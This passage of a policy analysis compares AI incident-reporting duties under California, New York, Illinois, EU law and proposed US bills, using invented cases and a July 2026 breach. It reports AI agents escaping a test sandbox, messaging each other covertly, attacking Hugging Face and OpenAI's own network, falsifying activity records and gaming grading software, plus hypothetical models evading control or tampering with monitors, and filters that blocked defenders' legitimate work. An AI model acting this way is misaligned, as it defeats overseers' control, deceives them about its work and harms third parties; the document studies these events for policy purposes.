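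### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and a lower bar for harm. Under Article 3, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
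- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU list, one death is enough to require a report, and a breach of fundamental rights can count without physical harm. The list has no equivalent of the American deception category. If a model deceived its developer and the company caught it before any damage, California might require a report, but Article 3 as worded would not.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about the incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days for these developers. Specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice,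 which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Code's deadlines as tiered by severity.

| What the model was involved in | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
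| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. Signatories also send updates while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They have longer to report a death than a ruined power network, perhaps because a disruption can spread while officials wait. Oddly, the deadline in a case like Tern's could depend on how quickly engineers restored the power. If they did so the same evening, the disruption was arguably not irreversible, and the ten-day deadline for the deaths would apply instead of the two-day one.

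Under the Code, a developer should provide more information than the American forms require. It should describe the chain of events, its response, its recommendations to the authorities, and eventually provide a root cause analysis. Officials trying to prevent a repetition would find this more useful than a short plain statement.

### What is in force in December 2026

Only one of the three state reporting duties, California's, applies today. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written before the governor signed the bill, gave 1 January 2026 as its effective date, and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) now runs an online portal for reports. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified section of the RAISE Act, has a note delaying the section to 1 January 2027. Illinois's act takes effect on the same day. Illinois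 postponed its framework and audit requirements to 2028, but the engrossed bill sets no later date for incident reports.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied Article 55 from 2 August 2025. It also gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. A company that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but it can dispute what "undue delay" means.

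The American rules may change again. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November 2026, announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The existing definition stands until legislators change it. In the other direction, a federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets.

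### Three invented cases

Suppose that on 3 February an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers, and the developer discovers this two days later. Nobody has been injured. The theft is not a critical safety incident in California, and it would not be one in New York or Illinois once their laws take effect. The weights may well be worth more than a billion dollars, and intangible property counts, but the mass-harm category requires the model to have done one of the three listed things, and here a human stole the weights. If the model had evaded the developer's control and copied itself out, there would at least be an argument that the incident qualified, although the developer would still have its own copy and might not have "lost" anything. A signatory to the EU Code would have to report the theft by 10 February. The Act's own definition does not mention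 stolen weights, so a company that had not signed could say that no serious incident had happened yet.

In the next case, a man bypasses a model's filters and asks it how to poison three relatives without being caught. He kills one and seriously injures the other two. The developer learns of the poisonings when detectives request the chat logs. Three victims are far below the mass-harm threshold, whether or not the poison counts as a chemical weapon. If the recipe is in an ordinary toxicology handbook, the exclusion for public information also applies.

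Three victims would be more than enough under the loss-of-control category, so the outcome depends on what "loss of control" means. The developer would say that the model was under its user's control throughout. A regulator could reply that a model whose filters have failed is no longer under its developer's control. The statutes do not settle the question, but the developer's argument seems stronger because they list a model "evading" control as dangerous conduct, which suggests something the model does for itself. The case for reporting would be much easier to make if an AI agent running a food factory had ignored its limits and poisoned three customers.

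New York is better placed than California to resolve the question because, as DWT notes, its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the state's act, while California's agency has no such general power. In the EU, the developer would probably have to report the poisoning within ten days, because someone died and the EU's AI Act covers indirect causes. A developer might object that the model did not malfunction when it answered the user, but a fairly good reply is that its filters failed.

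Finally, a developer's chemists test an unreleased model, which no one outside the test team has used, and find that it can guide a person with no training through making a nerve agent. None of the three states requires the developer to report this, and it is not a serious incident in the EU, because nothing has happened except a test. According to the legislature's findings in the Californian act, incident reports help the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but none of the four categories covers the emergence of such a capability. Officials might see the result in the periodic summaries that large developers send them about the risks of internal use, if the company's assessment covers it.

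The developer might have to file a report if the model also tampered with the monitoring software during the chemistry test. The exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception, and this test was designed to measure knowledge of chemistry. The developer would have to decide whether the tampering demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the nerve-agent result would make that increase hard to deny. A dangerous ability can therefore help make an incident reportable under the state laws, although the ability alone would not.

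New York's office might be able to go further by regulation. Wiley Rein's summary of the office's powers includes "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". It is unclear whether that covers requiring notice of a test result, and a developer would probably contest such a requirement.

### Reports received so far

There appears to be no public count of the reports California has received. The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains who can file but gives no figures, and nobody can obtain the reports through a public-records request. The governor's November announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but does not state how many, if any, were reported to the state as critical safety incidents.

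From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's first such report is due from 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A low number of incidents in California's report could mean that little had gone wrong, that developers had failed to report incidents, or that models had misbehaved in ways that injured nobody and so fell outside the definition.

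## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test case

The best-known case of AI models misbehaving without injuring anybody came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. AI agents running on two of the models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a small part. Most of the activity came from a research prototype of similar size, which OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups.

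OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given test problems with no solution and were looking for a way to trick the software that would grade their answers. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and some private data.

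### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's technical report, and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
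| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff trace suspicious network activity to a hacking test. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store. They rebuild it, and hacking tests resume on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion that week, tells the public and says it has informed law enforcement. It does not know which model the attacker used. |
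| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own network. They start shutting down the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports. |

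OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, sooner than any of the state laws would have required. The earlier warnings became public only in August. The company says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable model as "pre-release", but a week later it explained that the model was a prototype it had never planned to release. It first said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the marking worked. If the breach had been reportable in California, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, when METR's investigators had spent only two days at OpenAI.

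OpenAI let METR examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but not the earlier episodes in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the one from METR and its partner, Redwood Research, was 91. Even so, nobody independent had yet reported on what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June.

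Little is publicly known about what OpenAI told authorities privately. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in August that the company would share its technical report with "relevant government authorities". Neither statement, as reported, names an agency or a date.

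### The four statutory categories

Within days of OpenAI's first statement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a legal research institute, compared the breach with the definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur.

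Interference with a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The breach injured nobody, so this category does not apply, whatever the agents did inside OpenAI's network.

The breach partly fits the mass-harm category. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the category lists. But the harm fell far short of the category's casualty and damage thresholds, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing material, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

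The statute counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this incident does not qualify, though most people would call it a loss of control. The same behaviour would have been reportable if the agents had searched a hospital's network for their answers and harmed a patient.

That leaves deception of the developer, which can be reportable without any injury. The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven, because the agents might just have been trying every available means of solving the task. It was also unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

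METR's evidence a month later fills much of that gap. The agents studied how to alter or delete the records of their own activity. In about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, they had in places made it look as if they had run a different command. METR saw only small alterations, and the agents made them to fool the marking software, which they wrongly expected to check how they had found their answers. Still, the marking software belonged to OpenAI, and investigators depended on the same records to work out what had happened. The first condition is therefore probably met.

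The second is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, in which case the breach would not meet this condition. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set problems in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would falsify records or attack a real company.

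The requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. A regulator could answer that OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. But the regulator would have to connect the increased risk with the deception. The agents did most of their damage by exploiting software flaws, and falsifying a few records added little to the danger. It is doubtful at best that the breach met this requirement, and that doubt is enough for a developer to decide that it need not report.

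Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after the developer knows whether a model was deceptive and how much more dangerous it is, which the report is supposed to help officials find out. The evidence on falsified records supports their objection, since it became public more than six weeks after the breach, and only because OpenAI had chosen to let outside investigators in.

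California officials reached the same conclusion. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified to the State Assembly's privacy committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR had not yet published its findings. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

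The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway, because California's form requires little detail. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether similar incidents had come first. OpenAI's August report covers many of these points, and it is far longer than anything the law requires.

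They would have developers report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. Developers would report other events if the information was likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or showed that a safeguard had failed. Agencies would fill in the details through rules. The breach would plainly qualify. But "likely to change officials' understanding" is vague, and companies would need those rules to know which lesser events to report.

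The EU's Code of Practice fits this breach better. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have expired on 25 July. But the prototype that did most of the damage was never on the market, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the duty covered it. The Commission also could not fine developers until August. The authorities that OpenAI says it told may have included the EU's AI Office.

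### What a capability notice would have changed

OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anyone who knew the rating in June had reason to think the model could help a hacker break into a company like Hugging Face.

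The rating describes an ability, but the breach also depended on what the agents did when they were stuck, how they behaved in a large group, and how well OpenAI had sealed off the test. The rating therefore gave no warning that agents might attack a company nobody had told them to target. It also applied to the model that did less of the damage. OpenAI's framework requires routine tests of models the company plans to release, which did not include the prototype.

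A notice sent after the test result would also have come too late, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the test that was supposed to measure their ability. In the imaginary Tern case, by contrast, the evaluators discovered the model's ability three months before a gang used it.

By 5 July, OpenAI's staff already knew that agents in a previous run of the test had taken administrator control of an internal system. If the company had treated this as a sign that the prototype might have reached a capability threshold and had notified officials that day, the notice would have had a lead time of six days. Officials could not have warned Hugging Face, because nobody knew it would be the target. They could have asked OpenAI to keep the hacking tests switched off until it was sure that the environment was closed. But they would have needed to know about the escape to ask for this,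 and a notice that covered only the model's capabilities might not have mentioned it.

The UK government already had much of the information that a capability notice would contain. Its AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cited the institute's finding that such models were increasingly able to sustain long, complex hacking operations. That knowledge did not prevent the breach, which happened inside a company's test environment on another continent.

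A notice might have been more useful once the attack was under way. On 16 July Hugging Face could think of two explanations: a commercial model whose filters someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model with no filters. An official who knew that OpenAI was running hacking tests with the safeguards off would have had a third explanation, and could have called OpenAI that day instead of leaving it to make the connection on 20 July.

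Defenders could also have been better equipped. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users only after the breach. Coordinated disclosure, the 2024 proposal for warning defenders early, might have given some defenders that access in advance.

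The lesson is narrow. A serious event known worldwide can still fall outside California's incident duty, and no American capability duty existed to cover it. The breach is weaker evidence about capability notices in general, because many of the dangers they are meant for resemble Tern's, where someone misuses a model after its release and officials have months to prepare.

### Reactions in California and Congress

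State attorneys general reacted first. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, one of the 15, then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws.

The same day, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked the state on 21 August to make the law cover models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI also wanted developers to be required to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

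That wording closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July, because no third party was involved. It would cover the warnings of late May and June only if they counted as signs of a possible attack on an outsider. The proposal would also mainly require monitoring, so officials would learn of an incident only if the amended law required a report as well.

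OpenAI may have had several motives for asking California for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that such rules could protect established firms by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned California's governor a year earlier that young companies could not easily absorb the costs of compliance.

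Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might have found the weak test environment, but Wiener's claim is hard to check because the bill never took effect.

California does not appear to have amended the law since. In August it was unclear whether legislators could act before their session ended, and on 18 November the governor was still announcing recommendations for wider incident reporting. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model-containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, and pressed for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

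California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could do without an amendment. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single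 OpenAI out.

According to the complaint, as Xinhua describes it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the state learned of more than 50 undisclosed incidents through its investigation. California's reporting duty would have covered them only if they met its definition of a reportable incident, which the breach itself appears not to have met.

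## Triggers between capability and harm

The loss-of-control episodes in California's complaint against OpenAI are hard to classify. They are events, so a report about them would not be a capability notice, but the state laws mostly require incident reports only when somebody is hurt.

Legislators can place triggers at several points between the capability notice and the incident report. A developer might have to report an attack that failed only by luck, a model that evaded control without hurting anyone, or the theft of a model's weights. Other triggers don't depend on discovering anything. A developer may have to report because training used a certain amount of computing power, because it is about to release a model, or because three months have passed. These duties apply without anyone having to judge whether the model is dangerous, but officials may learn less from the reports.

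### Compute, release and the calendar

Training compute is the earliest trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

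California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. It determines which companies have duties, but a developer that crosses it does not have to tell anyone. Officials receive the EU's notice early, but they learn from it only that a large model exists or is coming, not what it can do.

The United States briefly had a fuller version. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It applied to companies developing or intending to develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help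 people make biological weapons or find software flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

Under the order, compute determined which companies had to report, but much of the report was about what their models could do. A company therefore had to share the results of any tests it ran, whether or not it thought the model was dangerous. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order on advanced AI sets up a voluntary framework.

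Compute triggers can apply to companies that supply computing power as well as to developers. CSIS points out that California's vetoed 2024 bill placed obligations on both, and that suppliers could tell officials about a training run the developer had not disclosed.

A release trigger applies later, when the developer has finished most of its testing and has more to report. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the company's assessment of the risks, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report on time. The AI Office normally receives the full report without redactions, whereas Californian officials may have to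 rely on a system card without the sensitive passages, which the developer has removed.

The developer chooses the release date, however, so a company that finds its model alarming and holds it back for six months delays the report by six months, while its own staff may be using the model every day. A more reckless company that releases at once would have to report sooner.

California's required summaries of the risks from internal use partly fill this gap. They are due every three months, but Cal OES quotes a clause that lets a large developer set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, without needing its approval. The summaries must cover "any assessment" of those risks, so a developer that had made none since its last summary could argue that it had nothing to send.

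With reports every three months, a finding waits about six and a half weeks on average. Suppose Tern's developer sent a summary on 9 March, the day before its evaluators saw the model break into the mock power network. The next summary would be due on 9 June, the day the gang got past the filters. It might not mention the test, because it only has to cover the risks from internal use and the gang was a customer. An advantage of a schedule is that officials notice when a report fails to arrive.

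### Events that injure nobody

Now suppose that three things go wrong at the same developer in April, before Tern's release. On 6 April, an outside tester with early access talks Tern into attacking a water company, and the attack fails only because the company's control system is off for maintenance. On 8 April, while working as a coding agent, Tern finds a password, leaves its restricted workspace and runs for an hour on another of the developer's servers before engineers stop it. On 10 April, an intruder copies Tern's weights.

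California probably would not require a report of any of these incidents, because nobody is injured and Tern has not deceived its developer. The incidents still raise different problems for anyone drafting a rule.

The water company attack is a near miss. In a loose sense, so is every weapons question that a filter blocks, and a rule that counted them all would produce an enormous number of reports. A workable definition therefore has to consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and what prevented it. If the filters stopped the attack, the developer has learned that they work, but if routine maintenance stopped it, the next attack may succeed. Gomez and Machado's criteria for alerting other countries, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, include near misses that reveal poorly controlled risks relevant to other developers or jurisdictions. The water company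 attack would meet that test if the tester's method also worked on other companies' models.

Tern's hour on the wrong server is an example of a model evading control. It is hard to decide how far a model has to get before a rule applies. The rule could cover any attempt, only successful attempts, or only those that take the model outside the company's network. It also has to account for tests in which developers deliberately give models the opportunity to misbehave.

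Theft of model weights is easier to define, because someone has either copied the weights or not. The developer is unlikely to see what the thief does next, so Gomez and Machado would treat theft as a trigger for immediate escalation, without waiting for confirmed harm. They would treat help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of developer control the same way.

### H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act

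The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is a bill that would put both ends of the range, and several points between them, into one federal duty. Its sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who calls it an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. The bill lists seven kinds:

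- (A) behaviour showing that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get past safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- (B) unauthorized access to weights, their theft, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy them out;
- (C) abilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
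- (D) evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research;
- (E) abilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them;
- (F) near misses related to any of these;
- (G) anything else relating to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation.

Clauses C, D and E would require capability notices. After the 10 March test, Tern's developer would have had to report by 17 March, without needing to wait for an attack or decide whether its safeguards were adequate.

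The word "could" sets a low bar in clause C, which covers any model that could "materially enable or accelerate" attacks at a scale or speed that could pose serious risks. That bar is well below OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity would probably qualify, as would most of its successors. The bill does not specify whether each new version needs its own report, or when the seven days begin for an ability, which, unlike an attack, does not occur on a particular date. The Secretary would have to settle both points in guidelines.

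Clause D seems not to cover what it was meant to cover. Researchers usually speed up their work by asking a model to do part of it, and a model that responds to a request is not acting "unprompted". The clause also requires evidence of what a model has already demonstrated. Anthropic's November finding was not based on its current models, so the company might not have had to report it under this clause.

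Clause A's exemption for tests is narrower than the one in the state laws. A developer could leave out behaviour that appeared only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided the model was not "in production deployment" and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in real use. If "in production deployment" means on sale, developers would have to report every successful deception test on a released model. If it refers only to how the testers ran the model, many would be exempt.

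Under the near-miss clause, the developer would have to report an event that was reasonably likely to occur and would have posed a serious risk, but was prevented only by luck, another party's actions or something else unrelated to its safeguards. The attack on the water company fits this description well. If the maintenance had stopped most of the attack and a filter had blocked the rest, the developer could decline to report it on the grounds that luck was not the only reason it failed. The clause is harder to apply to C, D and E, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to nearly have an ability.

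The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models that meet them. Because the bill does not rely on a compute threshold, it can cover small but dangerous models. But since only designated models are covered, a developer could argue that an unreleased model Commerce had never heard of was not yet covered. Designating whole classes of models in advance would solve this.

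Nobody could use a report as evidence in court against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate or punish the company, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use the information to prevent or reduce a danger, and a prosecutor who learned the same facts independently could still sue. It might be hard to separate preventing a danger from regulating the company that created it. For example, an agency that told Tern's developer to close a hole in its network would arguably be doing both.

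The Secretary could investigate, subpoena documents and witnesses, and fine a company up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate violation. If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, before the breach at Hugging Face. In July, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), listed it in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as its only sponsor and no amendments.

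### H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. The bill adopts much of California's law, including the term "critical safety incident" and its four categories, but removes the harm requirement from two of them. Unauthorized access to weights and loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

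The other two categories would hardly change. Mass harm would still require a catastrophe, and deception of the developer would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Oddly, a model that escaped without lying to anyone would be reportable however little danger it posed, while one that falsified its logs but did not escape would be reportable only if the developer judged that the deception met that standard.

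What developers must report depends heavily on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Tern's hour on the wrong server might count, because Tern left the workspace its developer had confined it to. The developer might reply that its engineers could shut Tern down at any moment and did so. If escaping confinement is enough, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, that they had taken administrator control of an internal system. It might have had nothing to report until later if the term covers only systems that the developer cannot shut down.

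The weights category has the opposite problem, since it is clear but very broad. An employee who opened a folder of weights without permission and then closed it would have had unauthorized access.

Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The duty would apply to every company that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's revenue. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though the bill directs the office to account for more efficient training methods, which would normally be a reason to lower it.

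Reports would be nearly as brief as in California, although the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Large developers, which the bill defines by revenue and spending on AI, would send a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months, or on another schedule if the Under Secretary agreed. In California, a developer can change the schedule just by informing the state. Any frontier developer would publish the results of its risk assessments by the time it released a new model, and would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it blacked out.

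Because no category covers a dangerous ability by itself, Tern's developer would not have had to send a notice in March. The bill's closest equivalent is a duty on outside verifiers. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess their safety measures continuously. If the organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. This referral could work as a capability notice sent by someone other than the developer. However, the requirement would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, and "imminent" might exclude an ability that nobody was yet preparing to use.

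| | California's law | H.R. 9477 | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test shows a dangerous ability | No report | Report within 7 days | No report from the developer |
| Near miss | No report | Report if only luck or outsiders prevented harm | No report, unless another category applies |
| Model evades control, no injury | Report only for deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Report, including attempts | Report within 72 hours if it is a "loss of control" |
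| Weights stolen, no injury | No report | Report, including credible attempts | Report within 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every 3 months | None | Summary every 3 months |
| Release of a new model | Public report | None | Public report, with any redacted text sent to Commerce |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. LawAI described the draft's reporting requirements as similar to California's and New York's, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified some differences. The draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it left out deception and exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. By July the sponsors had restored the deception category and removed the exemption from incident reporting.

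According to Trahan's summary, states could also no longer impose new obligations on developers for incident reporting, catastrophic-risk transparency or third-party audits. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The federal duty would cover more events than those laws do, but states probably could not later require capability notices.

The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan's press release *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an attempt to speed up work on AI. A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Neither H.R. 9477 nor H.R. 9925 appears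 to have passed the House since.

Members of Congress have also proposed competing legislation. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced on 19 November that three members were preparing a SAFE AI Act. The act too would require incident reports, but it would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors have published an outline and are still seeking comments on the text. In the Senate, Mark Warner has introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which aims to improve how the government tracks AI incidents and risks.

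### How broad should a trigger be?

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad compulsory triggers would produce too many trivial reports and reduce voluntary sharing by companies that fear penalties. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a bill before Congress, describes a NIST programme through which people could voluntarily report AI flaws, with a national database of the results.

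LawAI's researchers would require reports of model theft or loss of control whether or not they cause harm. Their argument is strongest for large disasters. If a cyberattack kills 60 people, officials will hear of it from hospitals and the police, so a report that requires proof of harm adds little except the name of the model. Officials cannot see a theft of weights or a model's escape inside a company's network, so a report of either gives them new information.

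Under the Forum's approach, the developer might respond to Tern's escape on 8 April by warning other companies that agents can find and use stray passwords, but it would not have to tell the government. LawAI's approach would require a report, and clause A of H.R. 9477 would require one by 15 April.

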